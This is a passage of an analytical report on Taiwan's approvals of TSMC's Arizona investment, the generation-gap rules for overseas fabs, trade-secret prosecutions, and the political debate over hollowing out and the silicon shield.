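| June 2024 | $5 billion | $16.5 billion |
| September 2024 | $7.5 billion | $24 billion |
| July 2026 | $20 billion | $44 billion |

The Tribune's *TSMC secures approval for USD 20 billion Arizona expansion* calls the latest approval the sixth, while Newtalk counts seven. The counts differ because the ministry gave two separate approvals in December 2020, one for $30 million to set up the subsidiary and one for about $3.47 billion to fund it.

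The review panel approved TSMC's $20 billion US investment on 2 July 2026, at a meeting that cleared nine major cases. Seven were investments abroad totalling $23.05 billion, 87% of it from TSMC, according to figures in 張 (2026), *台積電增資美國廠200億美元 擴建12吋晶圓廠 經濟部核准通過！*. At the same meeting, the panel let the memory maker Nanya put $1 billion into an offshore subsidiary, mainly to hold dollar deposits.

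The department said TSMC would use the money for a wafer fab and an advanced packaging plant in Arizona, and left further details to the company. Reports of the decision don't name a process node. The reviewers may have checked TSMC's plans against the N-1 or N-2 rule, but the public record doesn't show whether they did or which rule they used.

The $44 billion approved is about 17% of the $265 billion TSMC has pledged. The gap is smaller than this suggests, because the department counts only equity in the subsidiary, and TSMC Arizona can also spend loans, US grants and its own earnings. The department still expects more applications, given the size of the pledge.

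The timing of applications may weaken the review more than the fines do. TSMC raised its pledge from $65 billion to $165 billion in March 2025 but did not get approval for another capital injection until July 2026. By the time TSMC applies, it has usually announced the project and promised the chips to customers, and an American president may have taken credit for it. Taiwan's government could still refuse, but that would bring it into conflict with both Washington and Taiwan's largest company.

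The ministry's published record contains no refusal of a TSMC application for the United States and mentions no conditions. This is weak evidence that the review is a formality, since TSMC may talk to officials beforehand and leave out anything they would reject. But there is no public case in which the generation rule changed a TSMC plan.

On 4 December 2026, the day TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab, the panel approved about $1.88 billion for a plant TSMC plans to build with Sony, 鉅亨網 reported.

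### Counting the generations

Whether TSMC's Arizona fabs comply with the N-2 rule depends on whether A16, a variant of N2, counts as part of the N2 generation or as a new one. The table uses the newest process that TSMC has, or plans to have, in volume production by the end of each year.

| End of | Newest in Taiwan | Newest in Arizona | Gap if A16 belongs to N2 | Gap if A16 is its own generation |
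| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | N2 | N4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2027 | A16 | N3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2028 | A14 | N3 | 2 | 3 |
| 2030 | A14 | A16 | 1 | 1 |

TSMC's Arizona site passes the N-1 test in every case. It passes the N-2 test in 2027 only if A16 counts as a separate generation from N2. Tom's Hardware made the same point about the second Arizona fab. Taiwan's government has not publicly defined a generation, so it could count them in whichever way gives the result it wants.

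The 2028 and 2030 rows are less certain. If the third Arizona fab starts N2 production before the end of 2028, the gap that year falls by one in both columns. For 2030, I assume that A14 is still the newest process in Taiwan and that Arizona has reached A16. On those assumptions, Arizona would not meet the N-2 rule under either count. It would meet the rule if TSMC had started a full successor to A14 in Taiwan by then.

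Lin illustrated his rule by saying that if TSMC developed a 1.2- or 1.4-nanometer process in Taiwan, it could make 1.6-nanometer chips abroad. The 1.2-nanometer process would meet the two-generation requirement if it counts as a new generation after 1.4. With the 1.4-nanometer process, the gap would be only one generation (A14 in Taiwan and A16 in Arizona), however A16 is classified. Lin was either speaking loosely or describing a rule that is less strict than its name implies.

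His example would permit TSMC to make A16 in Arizona, which the company committed to do in its 2024 CHIPS Act award, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces CHIPS Incentives Award with TSMC Arizona*. If Taiwan enforced a full two-generation gap, TSMC might have to delay A16 in Arizona until it had a successor to A14 running in Taiwan.

It is also unclear when the government measures the gap. TSMC began building its third Arizona fab, for N2 and A16, in 2025, when N3 was still the newest process in volume production in Taiwan. If officials measured the gap at the start of construction, the fab would fail even N-1, because its planned processes were newer than N3. The policy only makes sense if officials compare the processes when the overseas fab starts production, which means they have to approve fabs based on a forecast. If TSMC's next process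 in Taiwan is late, or the Arizona fab is early, a fab that was forecast to comply could break the rule when it opens.

Neither rule limits how much a company can produce abroad. TSMC could put most of its N2 capacity in Arizona and still comply with the N-1 rule, as long as A14 was in production in Taiwan.

### Would the lag exist anyway?

Even without the rules, TSMC would probably keep most of its newest production in Taiwan. A new process needs constant adjustment in its first year or two, and the engineers who developed it are in Taiwan. Running it in Phoenix at the same time would mean copying a process that was still changing and splitting TSMC's most experienced people between two sites when it needed them most.

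TSMC's own plans also support this view. In 2022 it scheduled N3 for Arizona in 2026, by which time it expected to be making N2 in Taiwan. That was more than two years before ministers announced that N-1 would apply to the United States. When Kuo lifted the restriction in January 2025, TSMC did not then plan to launch a new process in Arizona first. Two months is too short to prove much, though, because TSMC plans its fabs years ahead.

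TSMC had planned to start N3 in Arizona in 2028, around when A14 was due to start in Taiwan, which would have left a gap of at least two generations. In 2026, after Lin's statement, it moved the N3 start up to 2027. If A16 belongs to the N2 generation, the earlier start means Arizona would no longer comply with N-2. The government does not seem to have objected.

So far, N-1 seems to describe how TSMC works more than it limits the company. The rule could still matter later, because TSMC plans a research center in Arizona, and a larger engineering team there would make it easier to launch new processes early. TSMC also lists A14 among the processes for its Phoenix sites. Under N-1, A14 could not start in Arizona until its successor had started in Taiwan, and under N-2 it would also have to wait for the process after that.

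The rule may also help TSMC in negotiations. If an American president demands the newest process first, the company can answer that its own government forbids it, which is easier than refusing by choice. An unwritten rule can serve this purpose, at least until US officials ask to see the text.

### Protecting the secrets themselves

Taiwan's rules against stealing chip technology are much stricter than its rules on investing abroad. In 2022 the legislature amended the National Security Act to give special protection to trade secrets in "national core key technologies". *營業秘密保護之研究*, by the Taipei prosecutor 楊石宇 (2024), examines this change. The science council keeps the list of technologies. According to Wang's *NSTC lists 22 technologies key to security*, the first list had 22 items, including the 14-nanometer process and advanced chip packaging. The chipmaking entry also covers everything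 below 14 nanometers, which includes all of TSMC's leading processes.

The list has since grown. 三立新聞網 reported that in November 2026 the council proposed extending it from 42 items to 46 and aimed to finish by the end of the year.

Anyone who steals such a secret for China, Hong Kong, Macau or a hostile foreign force faces five to 12 years in prison and a fine of up to NT$100 million. Stealing one for use elsewhere abroad carries three to 10 years. These penalties can apply to an engineer who photographs a few pages of process data. By contrast, a company that builds a fab abroad without permission would at first face a fine of at most NT$1 million.

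Taiwan also requires people who work on listed technologies with substantial government funding to get permission to travel to China, and this requirement can last for up to three years after they leave the job. It probably doesn't cover most TSMC engineers, since the company pays for its own research. Lin claimed more broadly that all qualified staff in the chip industry come under regulatory oversight.

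The best-known prosecution concerns TSMC's N2 process. In August 2025 prosecutors charged three current or former TSMC engineers. They said one of them, Chen Li-ming, had left for the Japanese equipment maker Tokyo Electron and got N2 data from former colleagues to help his new employer improve its etching machines and win orders to supply TSMC's N2 lines. They asked for 14 years in prison for Chen and for nine and seven years for the other two. In December 2025 they also charged Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese unit with failing to prevent the theft, and sought a fine of NT$120 million.

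Tokyo Electron is a TSMC supplier from a friendly country, so prosecutors clearly did not limit this law to Chinese spying. But the offense is taking secrets without the owner's permission. TSMC is using its own secrets when it sends a process to Phoenix, so the criminal law gives Taiwan's government no obvious way to stop it. The government has to rely on investment review instead.

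## The dispute in Taiwan over losing its chip industry

Taiwan's government and TSMC describe the overseas fabs as an expansion of the island's existing chip industry. The two main opposition parties, the Kuomintang (KMT) and the smaller Taiwan People's Party (TPP), say the fabs are causing hollowing out, the loss of an industrial base as companies move production abroad. Together the two parties hold a majority in the legislature, so they could pass legislation to address it.

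### The opposition's complaint

The argument intensified in March 2025, when TSMC announced at the White House that it would add $100 billion to its Arizona plans. A day later Fu Kun-chi, who leads the KMT's lawmakers, asked where Taiwan's security would be if TSMC became the "American Semiconductor Manufacturing Company". Former president Ma Ying-jeou, also of the KMT, accused President Lai Ching-te of "selling" TSMC to Trump, according to Michigan Public (2025).

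KMT lawmaker Wang Hung-wei pointed out that the pledge exceeded the central government's budget for the year, Taipei Times (2025) reported. That comparison doesn't mean much, because TSMC is spending its own money over many years. But Wang also asked what Taiwan had got in return. It had got very little at that point, and the tariff terms came ten months later.

Those terms didn't satisfy the opposition either. In January 2026, the month of the trade deal, KMT lawmaker Lin Pei-hsiang said this was not "reciprocal cooperation" but "a substantial hollowing out of our country". Ko Wen-je, the TPP's former chair, has described the Arizona plants as selling Taiwan out to the United States. Michael Turton quoted both in a March column in Taipei Times (2026), which also reported that the KMT and TPP were proposing a bill to limit transfers of chip technology. Turton thinks the charge is baseless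 but concedes that it finds a receptive audience, though this is his impression and not a poll result.

Turton calls the KMT and TPP pro-China, and Beijing makes the same charge as the two parties. Chen Binhua, a spokesperson for China's Taiwan Affairs Office, accused Lai's government of "voluntarily giving up TSMC" (translation by Taiwan Security Monitor). Beijing's agreement with the parties is not evidence for or against the charge.

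After TSMC's July 2026 expansion, the KMT's Lu Yu-ling asked Economics Minister Kung Ming-hsin whether the company had submitted the new $100 billion for investment review, according to SETN's *台積電加碼赴美惹「掏空台灣」疑慮！龔明鑫掛「這1」保證*. Wei had said in June that TSMC discusses new investment plans with Taiwan's government and announces them only once it has approval, SETN reported. But the ministry had formally approved only $44 billion for the United States when Wei announced a total of $265 billion. Wei presumably meant informal approval, which lawmakers cannot check.

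### The government's answer

President Lai told Arizona's governor in March 2025 that TSMC's investment there was the "best model" for chip supply chains that don't rely on China, Bodeen (2025) reported. In January 2026, Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun called the trade deal "an extension and expansion of Taiwan's technology industry" and denied it was a relocation, according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Denies US Deal Harms Economy as TSMC Builds Abroad* (2026).

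The government responded to the July expansion by citing its three priorities for keeping capacity, technology and suppliers in Taiwan. In September, amid reports that TSMC might build six more fabs in Texas, Science Minister Wu Cheng-wen said the policy of keeping TSMC's research in Taiwan "will never change" (SETN's *傳台積電擬赴德州設第2園區 吳誠文：根留台灣不會改變*).

These promises don't fit well with Premier Cho Jung-tai's reply when Fu challenged him over the 2025 pledge. Cho said the government could not dictate how private companies operate, Taiwan News reported. If so, ministers can't guarantee where TSMC will put its newest fabs. Cho added that the economics ministry would review major investments, but there is no public record of the ministry refusing any of TSMC's US applications.

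Economists outside the government have mostly agreed with it about the size of the risk. Lien Hsien-ming, president of the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research, a Taipei think tank, said in January 2026 that less than 15% of TSMC's advanced manufacturing would be in the United States by 2029. Lin Min, in a 2026 master's thesis at National Chengchi University, found little short-term risk of hollowing out or of losing technology, because TSMC's advantage depends on Taiwan's engineers and working culture, which rivals can't quickly copy. Lin argues mainly from theory, explaining why production might stay in Taiwan but not measuring whether it has.

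Lin also cites a different complaint, from a 2024 essay by Chang-Tai Hsieh, Burn Lin and Chintay Shih, that the CHIPS Act was pushing TSMC into wasteful projects. On this view, Taiwan could lose even if no fab closed there, because its best company would be putting money and attention in the wrong place. TSMC's record margins in 2026 are evidence against this so far, although a long AI boom can hide a lot of waste.

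### What has moved so far

People use "hollowing out" for several different claims, about capacity, research, investment, jobs and income. Capacity is the easiest to check:

| | Taiwan | Abroad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| N3 and N2 production, December 2026 | All of it | None |
| Advanced fabs and packaging plants running | 19 (July 2026) | 1, in Arizona |
| New advanced plants over the next several years | 13 | 5 or 6 |
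| N2 and newer capacity once Arizona is complete | About 70% | About 30% |

N3 and N2 made up 41% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, based on the figures in 张. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026) quotes the economics ministry's count of 19 plants. Kung said 16 plants were planned in Taiwan two weeks before Wei announced 13, and neither explained the difference. Both numbers are well above the overseas total, but they include packaging plants and count small plants the same as large ones.

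The 30% estimate dates from 2025, when TSMC's Arizona pledge was $165 billion, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple Silicon supplier TSMC to speed up construction of American chip plants* (2025). TSMC did not update the estimate when it raised the pledge to $265 billion.

If the July 2026 pledge adds two to four wafer fabs in Arizona, TSMC would have to add roughly five to nine in Taiwan to keep Arizona's share of capacity for N2 or newer processes at 30%. With no change in Taiwan, that share would rise to between 39% and 46%. These estimates assume that all fabs are the same size and that the four Arizona fabs for these processes in the 2025 plan made up 30% of capacity, which implies just over nine in Taiwan. The 13 planned plants might be enough, depending on how many are for packaging and how many were already in the 2025 plan. A fab in Texas would raise the American share further.

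Lien's 15% is consistent with the 30%. It refers to 2029, before most of the Arizona fabs are due, and "advanced" may include older nodes such as N5, which TSMC makes mainly in Taiwan.

The government's position on research rests more on a promise than on measurement. TSMC opened a research center in Hsinchu in 2023 with room for about 7,000 staff, and it is developing A14 in Taiwan. The effect of its planned research center in Arizona will depend on the work done there. Improving processes already running in Phoenix would take little from Taiwan, but developing the next node in Arizona would be a real shift. Staff numbers alone might not show which kind of work the center is doing.

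TSMC plans capital spending of $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026. It breaks this budget down by technology, not by country, so outsiders can't tell how much stays in Taiwan. If TSMC spent the $265 billion for Arizona evenly over ten years, it would spend $26.5 billion a year there, or about 43% of the 2026 budget. That share would be smaller if total spending keeps rising, and analysts on average expect it to reach about $75 billion in 2027.

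The cabinet also points to foreign companies' spending and investment in Taiwan. In a July statement that 台灣好新聞 published, spokesperson Michelle Lee said Nvidia now spends more than $100 billion a year there, AMD plans to invest more than $10 billion, and Micron is buying a factory for about $1.8 billion. Nvidia's spending presumably mostly pays for chips and servers. It shows that orders still go to Taiwan, but it isn't comparable with $100 billion of new fabs.

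There is little evidence that Taiwan is losing chip jobs to overseas fabs. Its chip industry had 34,000 vacancies in July 2025, according to Turton. The fabs are more likely to hurt the industry by drawing away experienced engineers, who are already in short supply. Suppliers may follow TSMC abroad, but the trade deal doesn't suggest an exodus, since TSMC's own pledges may account for all but about $50 billion of the promised company investment.

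The clearest case of production leaving Taiwan involves older chips. *TSMC Q1 Earnings*, from techsoda, reports speculation that TSMC has been moving mature-node equipment from Taiwan to its first Kumamoto fab to help make that fab profitable, and says Wei's comments seemed to confirm it. The opposition talks mostly about the newest chips, where its case is weaker.

Lee's main evidence on income was the value of Taiwan's chip output, which rose from NT$4.3 trillion in 2023 to NT$6.5 trillion in 2025, with a forecast of NT$8.4 trillion (about $260 billion) for 2026. The growth is strong, but it is an imperfect test because the figures appear to match those of Taiwan's chip industry association, which counts companies by where they are headquartered. If so, a wafer made in Phoenix would raise the total as much as one made in Tainan. Overseas production is still far too small to explain the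 growth, but the total could keep rising in the 2030s even if more production moved abroad.

Taiwan's government receives some income from TSMC wherever the chips are made. The government fund that owns about 6% of the company will collect roughly NT$37 billion ($1.2 billion) in dividends in 2026, at NT$24 a share. Exports and corporate tax are more at risk when production moves abroad, because chips made in Arizona are not Taiwanese exports and the United States can tax the profits on them first.

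### Room for more fabs in Taiwan

TSMC is increasing N2 output in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, and it expects annual capacity for the N2 family to more than double in 2027. In Tainan it plans to open a new N3 fab in the first half of 2027 and another a year later. It added the second in 2026 because customers wanted more N3 than it had planned for. The government plans to extend the Tainan science park, with space for a future 1-nanometer process, according to 台灣大紀元's *南科擴建園區 預留1奈米製程空間*.

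Taiwan can still build fabs quickly when it has a site. The Kaohsiung fab went from announcement to volume production in two years, an industry source said in SETN's *加碼對美投資！台積電擴建2奈米 產業人士曝「護國神山」5年計畫*. That period starts with the 2023 decision to use the site for N2, although TSMC first announced a Kaohsiung fab in 2021. The first Arizona fab took more than four years.

Sites for new fabs have become harder to find. In October 2023, TSMC dropped a plan to expand in Longtan, south-west of Taipei, after residents objected to losing their land. Electricity may be a bigger problem. The state utility Taipower expects chips and AI to add 5.3 to 5.4 gigawatts of demand between 2026 and 2030. Four power plants due to open in 2026 would supply 5.2 gigawatts, which leaves little to replace old plants. The government wants large users to install their own generation and storage.

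Water and staff are also scarce. The winter of 2025–26 was western Taiwan's driest since 1951, and fewer students are graduating in science and engineering. Lee has promised help with land, water and power, but the government can't produce thousands of engineers in a few years.

These limits weaken the charge that overseas fabs are hollowing out Taiwan's chip industry. If Taiwan lacks the power or staff for another fab, building it in Arizona doesn't take it away from Taiwan. Critics can answer that a shortage of engineers is a reason not to send them abroad. That is a good argument against sending hundreds of experienced people to start a new fab, but it is much weaker once local staff can run the fab.

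### The silicon shield

Fu and Ma were worried about war as well as industry. The silicon shield is the idea that dependence on Taiwan's chips protects the island, and the case against overseas fabs needs four premises:

1. The world, and the United States in particular, needs chips that only Taiwan can make in quantity.
2. A Chinese attack or blockade would cut off the supply.
3. Fear of that loss deters Beijing, or would bring Washington to Taiwan's defense.
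4. Fabs abroad make Taiwan's chips less necessary.

Other countries do depend on Taiwan for advanced chips. Turton puts its share of the most advanced ones at 90%, and no other country makes TSMC's N3 or N2. The supply would probably not survive a war. Fabs need steady power and a constant flow of imported parts and chemicals, so a blockade could stop them without damaging them. Even if China captured them intact, the Dutch, American and Japanese companies that maintain the machines would probably leave.

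It is much less certain that this deters Beijing. China has not invaded since TSMC was founded in 1987, but it did not invade in the decades before that either. Chinese leaders treat Taiwan as a question of sovereignty and might accept an enormous economic loss. US export controls have also reduced what China would lose, because they keep many of TSMC's best AI chips out of Chinese hands. Defenders of the shield can reply that China still buys many other Taiwanese chips and would suffer in a global slump, but much of that damage would come from sanctions and disrupted shipping, wherever TSMC had its fabs.

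The stronger version of the argument is that needing Taiwan's chips gives the United States a selfish reason to defend the island, and that TSMC's Arizona fabs weaken that reason. Supporters of the investment answer that it earns goodwill. Raymond Greene, Washington's representative in Taipei, called the July pledge a "powerful signal" of trust between the two sides, according to Focus Taiwan's *AIT welcomes TSMC's additional US$100 billion U.S. investment pledge* (2026). American scholars told CNA, Taiwan's national news agency, that such investments help Taiwan manage relations with the Trump administration.

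An editorial in Taipei Times (2025) went further and argued that Trump's commitment to Taiwan had grown with TSMC's pledge. It cited his remark at the White House that there would be "a big impact if something should happen with Taiwan". The remark is weak evidence, because Trump had just said that the United States would now have a large part of the chip business at home. He seems to have meant that the Arizona fabs would reduce that impact, which is closer to what Fu feared than to what the editorial argued.

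Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick offered a more practical reply in September 2025, arguing that the United States could not protect Taiwan if it relied on Taiwan for the chips it needed to do so. Domestic fabs would make it easier for the United States to fight a long war, but also to stay out of one. Which effect matters more depends on the president and on other reasons for defending Taiwan, such as alliances and control of the western Pacific.

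Fabs abroad have so far reduced the dependence on Taiwan only slightly. North American customers account for about three quarters of TSMC's revenue, so even 30% of the newest capacity would cover well under half of what they buy. The Phoenix fabs also rely on Taiwan for new processes and, for now, for much of their packaging. If a war cut them off from Taiwan, they could perhaps keep making their existing chips but would struggle to move to the next node.

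*U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity* (Tseng, Lin and Chao, 2026) reports that Kung gave a similar answer in July when asked about the shield, saying TSMC's plans show that Taiwan will stay central to its production. But the shield could weaken long before Arizona matches Taiwan's capacity. In an emergency, Washington could reserve Phoenix's output for weapons, communications and its most important data centers, and accept a shortage of chips for phones and laptops. The reserved uses would need far fewer chips than American companies buy in peacetime.
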